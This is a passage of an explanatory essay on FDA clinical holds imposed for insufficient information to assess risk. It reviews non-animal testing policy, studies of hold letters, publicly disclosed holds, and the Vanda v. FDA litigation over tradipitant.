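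A year later, FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reported that new policies had eliminated unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies. FDA had also expanded the use of other evidence in place of some cancer-risk studies, which can require more than 1,000 animals per product. Some sponsors can therefore omit a study that reviewers once expected, but FDA still has to answer the same question about risk.

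To judge whether data from new non-animal tests are sufficient, FDA needs to know how well the results predict what happens in people. In March 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on validating these methods (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance to Validate Non-Animal Testing Methods in Drug Development*, 2026). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft treats a method as fit for purpose if it helps FDA's drug center make regulatory decisions, for example by filling a gap in the data. A chip containing human liver cells might reveal damage that would not occur in rats or dogs. But it would not by itself identify a dose that is harmless to a whole body, and the calculation above starts with that dose.

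The regulations have changed more slowly than the statute. On September 21, 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and similar terms with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies". FDA says the rule does not prohibit animal studies or change evidentiary standards. It also released a database of 25 examples of how developers have used the newer methods.

The rule is not yet in effect. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) explains that the public can comment until December 7, 2026, and that FDA will withdraw the rule if it receives significant adverse comments. Otherwise, the earliest it could take effect is February 4, 2027. By July 2026, the Senate and House had passed different versions of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would require the same change, but the bill had not become law when the group wrote in September.

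Rise for Animals also objects that FDA applies a double standard by requiring validation for new methods when it never did for animal tests. The objection is strongest where animal results are known to predict human results poorly. But for some classes of drug, researchers can compare decades of animal results with what later happened to patients, and reviewers use those comparisons to decide how much weight to give an animal finding. A new method needs some comparable record before FDA can use it to judge a risk to people, even if the older tests were never formally validated.

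### What a sponsor can know in advance

The sponsor of a conventional pill can predict most of what FDA will want. For a four-week trial in healthy adults, M3(R2) recommends four-week toxicity studies in two species and tests of the drug's effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. It also recommends laboratory studies of how the body processes the drug, and tests for gene mutations and chromosome damage. The sponsor can commission all of these before filing the IND. AI developers have no agreed list of this kind.

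The sponsor cannot know in advance what the tests will show or how the results will be interpreted. An unexplained death in the dog study could lead FDA to ask for a follow-up study that no guidance document mentioned. FDA acknowledges in its starting-dose guidance that experts will often disagree about whether an effect in animals counts as adverse, and a different answer changes the NOAEL and every figure calculated from it.

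It is harder to predict how much information FDA will consider enough for a new type of drug or a new testing method. M3(R2) leaves the choice of tests for biotechnology products largely to separate guidance, and the 2026 draft on non-animal methods encourages sponsors who are unsure whether a method is suitable to consult the relevant review division. FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists situations in which the drug center is open to a smaller testing program, and also encourages sponsors to discuss their plans with FDA. These conversations can prevent a company from spending months on the wrong study, but they cannot rule out a hold, because FDA has not yet seen the results.

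Flexible standards make this uncertainty hard to avoid. When FDA consulted on guidance about reducing animal tests for cancer drugs, drug industry and laboratory animal groups asked it to stay flexible about when other data could be enough, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. With a fixed list, sponsors would know exactly what to submit, but some would have to run tests that reveal nothing useful about their drug.

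## What hold letters and studies of them show about the ground in use

FDA keeps its hold letters confidential, so nobody outside the agency can count how often it relies on the insufficient-information ground. Researchers with access to FDA's files have published totals for several groups of letters, and others have collected the holds that companies announced. Most of these researchers sort holds by scientific discipline rather than by legal ground. The disciplines are manufacturing, toxicology (mainly animal studies) and clinical (the plan for the human study and any results in people). Each includes holds for missing information and holds for known dangers, so readers have to use the deficiencies the researchers describe to infer how many holds rest on missing information.

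### The 125 holds of fiscal 2013

The most detailed study covers every IND that sponsors first submitted to FDA's drug center in fiscal 2013 (October 2012 through September 2013). The researchers found 1,410 of them in the center's internal database. FDA put 125 of these, or 8.9 percent, on hold in the first 30 days, and the researchers read the hold letters to find out why. Clinical problems appeared in 67 letters, product quality problems in 60 and toxicology problems in 39. Many letters cited problems in more than one discipline.

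The most common quality problem, in 22 of the 60 letters, was the lack of an appropriate certificate of analysis, which reports the test results for a batch of the drug. The researchers described this as insufficient information to assess the risks to participants, which is almost the wording of the regulation. Seven INDs lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section. In other cases the sponsor had measured impurities above acceptable limits, which is a known hazard rather than missing information.

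In most of the toxicology letters, the FDA cited animal studies that were inadequate or too few. Some sponsors had not tested the recommended species, and some had not followed good laboratory practice. But in about a third of the toxicology cases, the animals had shown toxic effects serious enough to prevent human dosing.

Across 62 of the 67 letters with clinical problems, FDA objected mainly to weak safeguards in the study plan, such as those for selecting participants, treating bad reactions and deciding when to stop dosing. None of the 62 concerned any sign that the drug had harmed people. The other five concerned known dangers of the drug or its class that the sponsor had not addressed. Similarly, FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include a protocol whose safety checks ignore toxic effects that researchers have already seen.

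Based on the 22 letters about missing certificates, roughly 18 percent or more of holds involved missing information. Counting the inadequate animal studies as well would raise the share to about a third if none were in the same INDs as the missing certificates, but the overlap cannot be calculated from the totals.

The clinical letters affect the estimate most and are the hardest to classify, because two different problems would both count as weak safeguards. If a protocol omits when investigators would stop giving the drug, FDA may not know how well the sponsor would protect participants. If the protocol has a stopping rule that would let patients become dangerously ill first, FDA knows the plan and can find the risk unreasonable. If all 62 of those letters were about missing information, the share would be at least half.

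Known hazards account for far fewer holds. Toxic effects in animals and the five unaddressed dangers account for about 18 of the 125, and excess impurities account for some others. So most holds on new INDs were not responses to observed harm, but it is less certain that most rested on the insufficient-information ground.

Within a year, 64 of the 125 INDs had become active, after a median of 111 days. The researchers concluded that sponsors could often resolve the deficiencies by submitting missing information or adding safeguards. This is consistent with many holds being about missing information, although nearly half of the INDs had not become active within the year.

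### What other reviews of FDA's files add

Similar gaps appear in cell and gene therapy, which a different FDA center regulates. Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues (2008), in *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, categorized each deficiency in the hold letters of the office responsible for these products and found that similar ones recurred across INDs. Wonnacott's presentation *CMC Issues for INDs* (2008) puts the study's sample at about 100 letters from 2002 to 2005 and lists tests that sponsors should run, including checks that the starting cells are sterile and free of viruses. A count of deficiencies by discipline would record both a missing sterility test and a failed one as manufacturing problems, so it would not separate missing information from evidence of danger.

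Information can also be insufficient when the sponsor has run all the tests. *Common Gene Therapy IND Deficiencies*, notes from ASGCT, a professional society for gene and cell therapy, lists differences between the product tested in animals and the one intended for people as a deficiency.

*An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, a poster from FDA's drug center by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, also covers manufacturing problems. They looked at more than 1,000 INDs that the center received between June 2016 and June 2021, and categorized the quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research INDs that FDA had put on hold. The center receives about 1,500 new INDs a year, so the total for five years would be closer to 7,500, and dividing the 358 holds by 1,000 would overstate the share of INDs that FDA puts on hold. The poster's category of "quality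 related safety issues" includes both harmful impurities and unidentified ones.

FDA examined INDs for cancer drugs submitted from 2014 to 2017 and found that it had put 75 of 956 products on hold. According to the Medscape article *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), two thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 study began. They usually involved questions about safety, the first dose, the plan for raising the dose, or who could take part. First-in-human trials and sponsors with little trial experience accounted for most of them. A question about the first dose could mean that the dose was too high or that the animal data did not support any particular dose, so this analysis does not distinguish between the two grounds either.

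*Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers all 739 INDs for plant-based drugs that FDA received through 2020. It explicitly mentions missing information, but counts it together with safety concerns. FDA initially held, or sponsors withdrew, about a quarter of the INDs for one or the other of these reasons. Missing information could well be common here, since a plant extract can contain many substances, but the combined figure cannot confirm it.

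### Holds that become public

The holds that companies announce look quite different. Researchers found 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021, of which 29 were for toxicity, seven for manufacturing and three for other reasons. The consultants Shields and Mittal (2023) found a similar pattern in *Growing Pains in Cell and Gene Therapy*. Of 65 holds on these therapies over five years, they attributed 49 to clinical safety and 14 to manufacturing.

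In August 2026, for example, FDA halted testing of a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, 2026). It was the program's second hold that year.

However, a hold that Shields and Mittal categorize as "clinical safety" may rest on insufficient information rather than a finding of danger. One such hold involved AT845, Astellas's gene therapy for Pompe disease, which weakens the muscles. FDA stopped the trial after a participant developed nerve damage that affected sensation. Its stated reason was that it had insufficient information to assess the risks to participants, and it asked for more information about the case.

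Given that case, some of the 29 toxicity holds on cancer drugs may also have rested on missing information rather than a finding of unreasonable risk. After a death or serious injury, FDA may not know whether the drug was responsible, whether the dose matters or which patients are vulnerable.

### Why public holds look different

Part of the contrast comes from timing. The 2013 study included only holds from the first 30 days after a sponsor filed an IND. Many of those drugs had never been given to people, so no one could have been injured. The public counts include trials already under way, where participants can be injured. Even if every hold were public, FDA would probably cite observed harm more often in trials under way than in first submissions.

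Disclosure probably widens the difference. FDA does not announce holds on individual INDs, and neither companies nor universities have a general duty to tell the public. Publicly traded companies usually announce holds because of their obligations to shareholders. Of the 125 holds in the 2013 study, 65 were on research INDs, whose sponsors often have no shareholders. A private company can also fix a missing certificate without investors or the public hearing about it.

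The public sample is also small. A Wall Street Journal analysis of FDA records, cited in *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?*, found 747 holds in 2022 alone. Researchers who looked for public holds on cell and gene therapies found 33 from 2020 to 2022. Most of the 33 followed clinical problems such as a death or an injury in an early trial.

A death in a large trial is hard to keep secret because investigators and patients have to be told why treatment has stopped, and the death can change how investors value the company. A request for more animal data before a trial starts may attract little attention, especially if the company never announced that it had filed an IND. This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require a list of holds that includes the unannounced ones.

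Companies' announcements may also distort the reasons for the holds that do become public. OncLive's *FDA Releases CRLs for Previous Drug and Biologic Product Applications* describes a 2015 analysis by FDA researchers, which found that companies left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns when they announced that it had declined to approve their products. Those announcements were about refused approvals, not holds, but a company has much the same incentive in both cases. "FDA has asked for more information" sounds better than "FDA thinks our drug may be dangerous", so public statements could make missing information look like a more common ground for holds than it is.

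FDA has since begun to publish rejection letters, under a policy that does not cover hold letters. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, FDA released about 200 in July 2025 and 89 more that September, and a company later challenged the policy. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner, and colleagues proposed that FDA disclose every hold and summarize its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting it. If those summaries included the legal ground, researchers could count insufficient-information holds directly.

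### What FDA asked for in individual cases

Until then, what outsiders know about individual cases depends largely on what companies reveal. In January 2022 FDA put a hold on the IND for DYNE-251, Dyne Therapeutics' drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that FDA wanted more clinical and non-clinical information. Dyne planned to respond in mid-2022, largely with data from studies it had already finished or begun, so the hold looks like a dispute about when the evidence would be ready.

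FDA made a more specific request about BEAM-201, a leukemia treatment that Beam Therapeutics makes by editing the genes of donated immune cells. Gene editing can rearrange DNA or cut it in the wrong place. According to Shields and Mittal, FDA asked for additional control data from Beam's tests for rearrangements, and for further analysis of some experiments on unintended edits. Reviewers need control data, which show how often rearrangements occur in unedited cells, to tell how many are due to the editing. FDA lifted the hold after 126 days.

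Shields and Mittal count this as a manufacturing hold, although FDA's question was whether the edited cells could harm patients. The case illustrates how little a reader can infer about a hold's ground from its discipline. Beam had run the relevant tests, but FDA could not fully interpret the results.

Simufilam is the most surprising recent case because it had already been tested in large trials. *Simufilam, a small molecule with a favorable clinical safety profile*, a research summary funded by the drug's developer, Cassava Sciences, describes two Phase 3 trials with 1,929 Alzheimer's patients. It reports that no serious adverse event in these or any other human studies appeared to be related to the drug. Cassava then planned a small trial in people with epilepsy caused by tuberous sclerosis complex, a genetic disorder that produces benign tumors.

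In December 2025 FDA confirmed in a letter that Cassava Sciences' epilepsy trial was on full hold. According to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a notice to investors, Cassava had to provide more information, including more preclinical data, and change the design of the trial. The notice does not identify the missing data. Cassava had to abandon its plan to start the trial in the first half of 2026.

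FDA lifted the hold on September 22, 2026, about nine months after the letter. By then the company had changed its name to Filana Therapeutics. secwatch.observer's *FDA lifts clinical hold on Filana's simufilam, enabling Phase 2a trial* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, describes a 16-week trial that will compare two doses in about 40 people aged 12 to 55. The age range may be one reason for the hold, because most people with Alzheimer's are much older, and even a good safety record in that group would not show how the drug affects a 12-year-old with epilepsy. Whatever FDA's reason, a large amount of human data did not settle the risk of this study.

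FDA also lifted a hold after new evidence on ARD-101, Aardvark Therapeutics' drug for Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes constant hunger. *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (The Biotech Times, 2026) reports that FDA cleared the IND after cardiac safety studies found no events at therapeutic doses. This may be a mixed case, in which a warning sign about the heart left FDA unsure whether the intended dose was safe. A study at that dose could answer the question without showing that the drug was harmless at every dose.

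### Effects beyond the holds themselves

Some critics worry that FDA could ask for information mainly to give itself more time. In a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), members of Congress warned FDA's biologics center not to use holds to gain extra time to review a study plan. The insufficient-information ground would suit that purpose well, because a reviewer short of time can usually think of something else to ask for. The studies of hold letters cannot show whether this happens, because they record what FDA requested, not whether the reviewer needed it.

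The possibility of a hold also affects sponsors who never receive one. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, the biologics center's acting director, wrote that sponsors are unsure what FDA needs for a Phase 1 trial and routinely submit too much data because they fear a hold. Mikhail was arguing for FDA's new pilot program and gave no figures. If the claim is right, counts of holds understate the ground's influence because they leave out the extra tests sponsors run to avoid a hold.

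## Vanda v. FDA, the case that tested the ground in court

Hold letters are normally confidential, but a lawsuit made parts of one public. In December 2018 FDA barred Vanda Pharmaceuticals from keeping patients on the drug tradipitant for more than three months, because the company had not run a long enough study in dogs or another non-rodent animal. Vanda sued, and in January 2020 Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled for FDA. His opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, gives FDA's reasons and addresses each of the company's objections.

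### Three months of dog data and a 12-month plan

Vanda was testing tradipitant as a treatment for gastroparesis, a chronic but nonfatal disorder in which the stomach does not empty properly, causing nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. In September 2016 the company filed an IND for a four-week trial, supported by toxicity studies lasting six months in rats and three months in dogs. FDA let the trial proceed.

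In April 2018 Vanda proposed to extend treatment by 12 months. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Complaint to Set Aside Agency Action and for Declaratory Relief* (2019), some patients and their doctors had asked for the extension because the drug was helping and the alternatives were poor. The only approved drug for gastroparesis carried a warning against taking it for more than 12 weeks.

FDA refused, saying it did not have enough data on long-term use and would need a nine-month study in a non-rodent species, the length ICH M3(R2) recommends. When Vanda cut the extension to eight weeks, FDA accepted it because patients would then take the drug for no longer than the dogs had.

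Vanda tried to appeal within the agency, but FDA rejected the request because the company had withdrawn the 12-month plan, which left nothing to dispute. Vanda says it withdrew the plan only because FDA had threatened a hold. The company then resubmitted the plan. FDA staff consulted an internal policy council, which agreed that the nine-month study was necessary. FDA imposed a partial hold on December 19, 2018.

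In the hold letter, FDA gave the deficiency as "Insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects", explaining that Vanda's nonclinical data did not support trials longer than three months. FDA cited the regulation on holds, but it also wrote that M3(R2), a nonbinding guidance, "required" nine-month studies, and this wording gave Vanda its best argument.

FDA offered a compromise. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals, the company could have resumed longer human studies before the nine-month study ended if it added extra animals and killed some partway through to get early results. Vanda refused, saying that it did not oppose animal research in general but would not kill more dogs, typically young beagles, for a study it considered scientifically pointless.

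The company also pointed out that more than 600 people had taken tradipitant without any worrying sign. How long each person took the drug matters more than how many people took it, because even many short treatments cannot reveal harm that takes a year to develop.

### The second explanation

Vanda sued in February 2019. About a week later, FDA asked Bates to send the case back so the agency could answer Vanda's scientific arguments and clarify the legal status of the guidance. Bates agreed, writing that this would let FDA "cure its mistakes".

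FDA kept the hold and issued a much longer explanation, the Remand Response. In the first part, FDA said the existing non-rodent studies of tradipitant showed troubling signs of toxicity. These signs did not rule out short human trials, but FDA wanted to know whether they got worse with longer dosing before it allowed long trials. It also compared tradipitant with casopitant, a similar drug. In the second part, FDA argued from published research that, for drugs in general, nine months of testing in a non-rodent species was the scientific minimum for long-term human studies.

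Vanda objected that FDA had made up these reasons after the fact. Courts do not let an agency defend a decision with reasons that first appear in its lawyers' arguments, but after a case goes back to the agency, officials may expand on reasons they already had. Bates therefore looked for evidence that FDA had these reasons in December 2018. The policy council's report and slides from that month discussed the harmful effects in dogs, and FDA reviewers had noted them as early as 2016. The general argument dated back to the hold letter, which cited research showing that some toxic effects appear late in a study without any earlier sign.

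Bates added, as a fallback, that if the Remand Response was a new decision rather than an explanation of the old one, its reasons could not be late.

This part of the ruling is generous to FDA. A sponsor receives the hold letter but not the council's slides, and Bates acknowledged that the letter could have been clearer about tradipitant. Vanda claimed that FDA had agreed during their discussions that the animal studies raised no safety concerns. A sponsor that has to sue for a full explanation of why its data fall short cannot easily fix the problem in the meantime.

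Vanda also complained that FDA had added new studies to support its position while disregarding studies that the company cited in its complaint and others that the Humane Society, an animal welfare group, had mailed to the agency. Bates replied that FDA had to consider only the evidence properly before it. Vanda could have sent its studies with a written request to lift the hold, which FDA would have had to answer within 30 days. The company said that would have been pointless, but Bates disagreed. Because a judge will generally consider only the evidence in the agency's file, a sponsor does better to submit its best evidence before going to court.

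### Whether FDA treated guidance as law

FDA had not put M3(R2) through the public-comment process for binding rules, so Vanda argued that the agency could not require a nine-month study just because the guidance called for one.

Bates did not decide whether this argument would have succeeded against the original letter alone. By the time he ruled, FDA had used the underlying research to justify the nine months and mentioned the guidance only as part of the history. He also noted that M3(R2) describes its study lengths as "recommended" and that FDA had named the regulation as its legal authority from the start.

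In a second version of the argument, Vanda claimed that the Remand Response was itself a new binding rule, because FDA now read the regulation's requirement of "adequate information" from animal or laboratory studies as meaning nine months. Bates held that FDA had decided only what was adequate for a 12-month study of tradipitant. An agency may work out case by case what a broad regulation requires.

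The distinction makes less practical difference than it might seem to, because FDA can still ask nearly every sponsor for nine-month studies if it is willing to justify the demand each time and consider exceptions. FDA had described nine-month studies as the accepted minimum for long-term trials in general, and Bates accepted that the agency might reach the same result in similar cases.

Vanda has since tried to find out how often FDA waives the nine-month study. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 lists 18 lawsuits it has brought for FDA records, including records of any such waivers. Waivers would support FDA's claim that the guidance is not binding, but they would also oblige the agency to explain why it did not grant one for tradipitant.

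Vanda also made a more basic argument in its complaint, that the statute allows a hold only if FDA finds an unreasonable risk or relies on a reason established by regulation, and that FDA had done neither. The insufficient-information ground is a reason established by regulation, so the argument works only if FDA was really enforcing the guidance. Bates did not discuss the statutory clause at length, but he wrote that FDA could legally impose a hold if Vanda's submission lacked sufficient information. He did not require FDA to find that tradipitant was dangerous.

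### Whether dogs predict harm in people

Vanda accused FDA of ignoring one study of animal testing and misreading another. FDA had addressed the first, by Parkinson and colleagues in 1992, in the Remand Response. It described the study as early work that prompted regulators to carry out a larger analysis, and then relied on later research.

The second paper, by Broadhead and colleagues, compared rodent and non-rodent studies of different lengths. Vanda's lawyers said it concluded that there was too little evidence to support or refute the routine use of dogs, but later acknowledged that the statement came from an earlier study. Broadhead and colleagues had found that in 62.5 percent of cases, longer dog studies revealed toxic effects that the rodent studies had not. Bates ruled that Vanda had not shown FDA's reading to be unreasonable, as it was required to do, and he did not try to decide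 which side understood the research better.

The 62.5 percent figure is a good reason to test a second species. It is a weaker reason to test dogs for nine months instead of three, and it does not show how many of the effects would also occur in people. Vanda argued that FDA had never analyzed how well dog studies predict human harm.

Bates conceded that FDA had cited no studies for its general statement that animal findings apply to people. He found support for the statement in common sense and in the law, which then required sponsors to submit animal tests before human trials. He wrote that a company that doubted the value of animal testing should direct its objection at the statute and regulations.

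FDA also had reasons specific to tradipitant. Two strains of rat had reacted differently to the drug, and results from another species could help show which reaction was relevant to people. Vanda had told FDA, in a separate IND, that dogs process tradipitant in a way consistent with the human data. Without the longer dog study, FDA would have had to extrapolate from three months of data or learn of any long-term harm from the human trial.

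The general part of this reasoning has been weaker since the 2022 amendment removed the statute's reference to animal tests, because a judge can no longer infer as easily that the law assumes animal studies predict human reactions. The points about the rats and about Vanda's own statement do not depend on the old wording.

The Humane Society wanted to file a brief arguing that dogs are poor models and that computer models might do better. Bates refused, partly because the brief relied on studies not in FDA's record.

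### Why "adequate information" was enough of a standard

Vanda's remaining arguments concerned FDA's reasoning about tradipitant. One was that this reasoning followed no standard. If a regulation requires only "adequate" information, a sponsor cannot tell in advance what will be enough, and a reviewer can always ask for more.

Bates answered that lawmakers and agencies often use open-ended words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", which give an agency wide discretion. When an agency must draw a line, a court will generally uphold the line unless it is patently unreasonable and unrelated to the problem the agency is trying to solve. FDA did not have to prove that nine months was exactly right.

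The rule's purpose partly defines how much information is sufficient. There must be enough to judge whether a particular trial would expose people to unreasonable risk, so a demand unrelated to that risk would fail. This does little to help a sponsor predict what FDA will require. Vanda could have found the nine-month figure in M3(R2), but it could not have known from the regulation alone whether FDA would accept something else.

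FDA still had to show that it had examined the relevant evidence and that its decision followed rationally from the facts. It did so by pointing to harmful effects in the three-month dog studies, findings from similar drugs, and research in which longer studies had revealed harms that shorter ones missed. Because Vanda wanted to treat people for a year, this evidence gave FDA a reason to ask what a longer dog study would show. FDA did not have to prove that tradipitant would probably hurt anyone, or that the new study would find anything.

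Vanda also pointed to a disagreement inside FDA, citing a 2005 memo in which an agency official wrote that one tradipitant study showed no significant adverse effects. Bates held that an agency may take a different view from one of its employees. The memo also gave Vanda little support, because the same official had concluded that the study did not adequately characterize the drug's toxicity.

### Would the hold have survived without the warning signs?

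The dog findings make the case an imperfect test of the ground, because FDA already had some evidence of possible harm. FDA did not say the findings made tradipitant too dangerous to study, and it allowed three months of treatment.

Even if the dogs had stayed healthy for three months, the second half of the Remand Response would apply, because FDA argued there that some harms do not appear until later. Under the regulation, FDA would still have to decide whether the file contained enough information for a 12-month trial. And Bates relied on FDA's general scientific argument when he found that the agency had justified the study independently of the guidance.

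On the other hand, Bates pointed to the specific findings in dogs and in similar drugs when Vanda called the decision standardless. He also answered Vanda's claim that the decision was in effect a binding rule by saying it was specific to tradipitant. If the dogs had stayed healthy, FDA's reasons would have been much the same as for any other drug that people take for a year, and both answers would have been weaker.

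The hold would probably have survived, because the court deferred heavily to FDA on scientific questions, but only if the agency had explained why tradipitant should not be an exception. The conflicting rat results would have helped. The original letter might well have failed on its own, since it relied on a guidance "requirement" and a single scientific article, and FDA asked for a chance to improve the explanation. The ruling therefore strongly supports holding a study when the evidence is incomplete and includes a warning sign, but gives weaker support when the only problem is that no one has investigated the risk.

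### How far the precedent reaches

After the ruling, Vanda said it was considering its next steps, according to RAPS's *Court sides with FDA in Vanda clinical hold suit*. Vanda did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Other judges can follow a district court's reasoning if they find it persuasive but do not have to.

Bates concluded only that FDA had given a rational explanation for the hold, and a court can reach that conclusion about a decision it would not have made itself. In a later case, the government overstated his ruling when it told the Supreme Court that he had agreed there was "no question" about the scientific basis for the hold (*Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA* (2025)). In the opinion, those words appear in a summary of FDA's argument.

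The law on deference to agencies has also changed since 2020. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Bates relied on two Supreme Court decisions from 1983, *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas*, and never cited *Chevron*. *State Farm* requires a rational link between an agency's evidence and its decision. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts must be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific judgments at the limits of current knowledge. *Loper Bright* did not overturn either 1983 decision, so a judge reviewing the same dispute today would still give FDA considerable room to decide whether three months of dog data can support a year of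 human treatment.

The change does matter for questions about FDA's legal powers, such as whether the agency may stop a study without finding an unreasonable risk. FDA has a strong position on that question even without deference, because the statute allows holds for other reasons established by regulation. Another question is whether FDA can still insist on an animal study after the 2022 amendment. A court would have to interpret the amendment itself, and would give FDA's reading less weight than courts once did.

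An appeals court has since mentioned the tradipitant hold, but only as background. Vanda had asked for fast-track status, which gives a drug for a serious disease more help from FDA during development, and the agency refused. *DC Circ. Judges Ask If It's Too Late To Fast-Track Gastro Drug* (Foretek, 2024) reports that at a September 2024 hearing, the judges asked why the company had not completed the animal studies. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the refusal that December. Its opinion described the hold as authorized by the statute, but the court did not have to decide whether the hold was valid. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 2025, which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

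### The motion sickness hold

Vanda was also developing tradipitant to prevent vomiting from motion sickness, and FDA imposed a partial hold on that research too. Vanda says in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that the hold limited each patient to 90 doses over two years. FDA wanted a non-rodent study of at least six months before it would allow more doses.

Ninety doses is about three months of daily use, which matches the length of the existing dog studies. But someone who takes a pill before each boat trip might spread 90 doses over many months. The exception in M3(R2) for drugs people take only occasionally may be why FDA asked for less than it had for gastroparesis.

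Vanda sued in Florida in January 2025, arguing that the 2022 amendment allowed alternatives to animal testing. The court never ruled on that argument. In August 2025 Vanda won an appeal over a different drug, Hetlioz, when the D.C. Circuit set aside FDA's refusal to hold a hearing on the drug's use for jet lag. That October Vanda and FDA agreed to settle or pause several disputes. Vanda dropped the Florida lawsuit, and FDA promised to review the hold again quickly.

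FDA lifted the hold on December 4, 2025. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*, which reflects Vanda's account, FDA accepted that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction rather than a chronic condition. Each use of the drug would therefore count as a response to a single event, and Vanda would not need the six-month dog study.

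Vanda's account mentions no new animal data. If the account is complete, the file became sufficient because FDA changed its view of how people would use the drug. The reversal also suggests that the warning signs in the three-month dog studies were not enough by themselves to justify another dog study, since FDA dropped the demand despite them.

Later that month FDA approved tradipitant for motion sickness under the brand name Nereus. Vanda began selling it in May 2026.

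### The 2026 lawsuit over gastroparesis

The settlement did not resolve the original dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026) reports that Vanda filed another lawsuit in the district court in Washington on April 27, 2026. FDA has placed a partial hold on the 52-week safety study of tradipitant that the company wants to run in patients with gastroparesis.

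Vanda Pharmaceuticals says FDA's two reasons were that the company had refused to run a non-rodent toxicity study of at least nine months and that FDA had refused to approve the drug for gastroparesis.

Bates upheld the first reason in 2020, but Vanda now argues that the 2022 amendment allows nonclinical studies to include non-animal alternatives. Any alternative would still have to help FDA assess a year of treatment, and the government has maintained that Vanda refused to provide either the nine-month study or an adequate alternative. The court may therefore have to decide what the statute now allows, without deferring to FDA, and then whether FDA reasonably found Vanda's evidence insufficient, a question on which it still owes the agency a great deal of deference.

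The second reason is new. BioSpace's *After Letter to Commissioner, FDA Finally Gives Vanda Reason for Rejection* reports that FDA rejected the gastroparesis application after a late-stage trial failed to show a statistically significant effect on nausea. In March 2026 FDA also refused to hold a hearing on the application. Vanda responds that a decision about marketing a drug does not settle whether a company may study it.

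Vanda is right that drug approvals and clinical holds follow different standards. A sponsor often needs further trials because FDA found its first application too weak, and it could never collect the missing evidence if every rejection also blocked research. The failed trial could still support a hold on the unreasonable-risk ground, since it gives patients less reason to expect a benefit, but it does not explain why FDA would lack the information to assess the risk.

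The approval for motion sickness also makes the hold awkward for FDA, because a doctor could in principle prescribe Nereus to a patient with gastroparesis for a year, while Vanda is barred from studying what happens. FDA can reply that it approved the drug for occasional use, and that the approval doesn't cover taking it every day.

The lawsuit was still pending when Vanda reported its second-quarter 2026 results, and so was a separate petition asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn FDA's refusal to approve the drug or hold a hearing. If Vanda wins that petition, FDA's second reason for the hold will be harder to defend, but the company will still have to address the missing nine-month study.

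## Whether missing evidence is a good reason to stop a study

Judge Bates ruled that FDA could lawfully stop Vanda's study for lack of evidence. Whether an agency ought to have that power depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which means both having to produce the evidence and losing if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Under the insufficient-information ground, FDA has to explain what is missing, but the sponsor has to produce it, and the study stays on hold in the meantime.

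The argument for this arrangement has four premises:

1. Nobody should expose people to a risk that no one can assess.
2. The sponsor controls the information about its drug and can produce more of it most cheaply.
3. The reviewer has little time and cannot run the tests.
4. The sponsor can end the delay by supplying the missing data.

If all four premises hold, the sponsor should bear the burden. The first is a moral claim, while the other three are factual and can be true of one study but false of another.

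### How much uncertainty people should accept

Testing cannot remove all uncertainty, and researchers run first studies in people because animal data cannot show for certain how people will react. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. The developer had run the animal studies that regulators expected, with reassuring results, but all six men became critically ill within a day.

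Every study has unknown risks, so FDA would have to refuse them all if it required certainty. To avoid a hold on this ground, a sponsor needs only enough evidence for FDA to tell whether the risk is acceptable. The TGN1412 trial shows that even a complete application can mislead, but it doesn't show that FDA could judge risk as well without the evidence. The trial also shows the value of other safeguards, such as spacing out doses. The investigators dosed the men minutes apart, and if they had waited a day after the first man, they would probably have injured one person instead of six.

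Another objection is that adults can consent to a risk that nobody has measured. This is most persuasive for a patient who is likely to die before anyone could finish the missing study. It is much weaker for a healthy volunteer, who would be accepting a risk of liver damage that a four-week animal study might have revealed. FDA's guidance on animal studies makes roughly the same distinction, allowing more flexibility for seriously ill patients.

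### Why the sponsor should produce the evidence

The sponsor makes the drug, holds the laboratory results and often stands to profit if the study succeeds. FDA would need a supply of the drug and a laboratory to run a three-month dog study itself.

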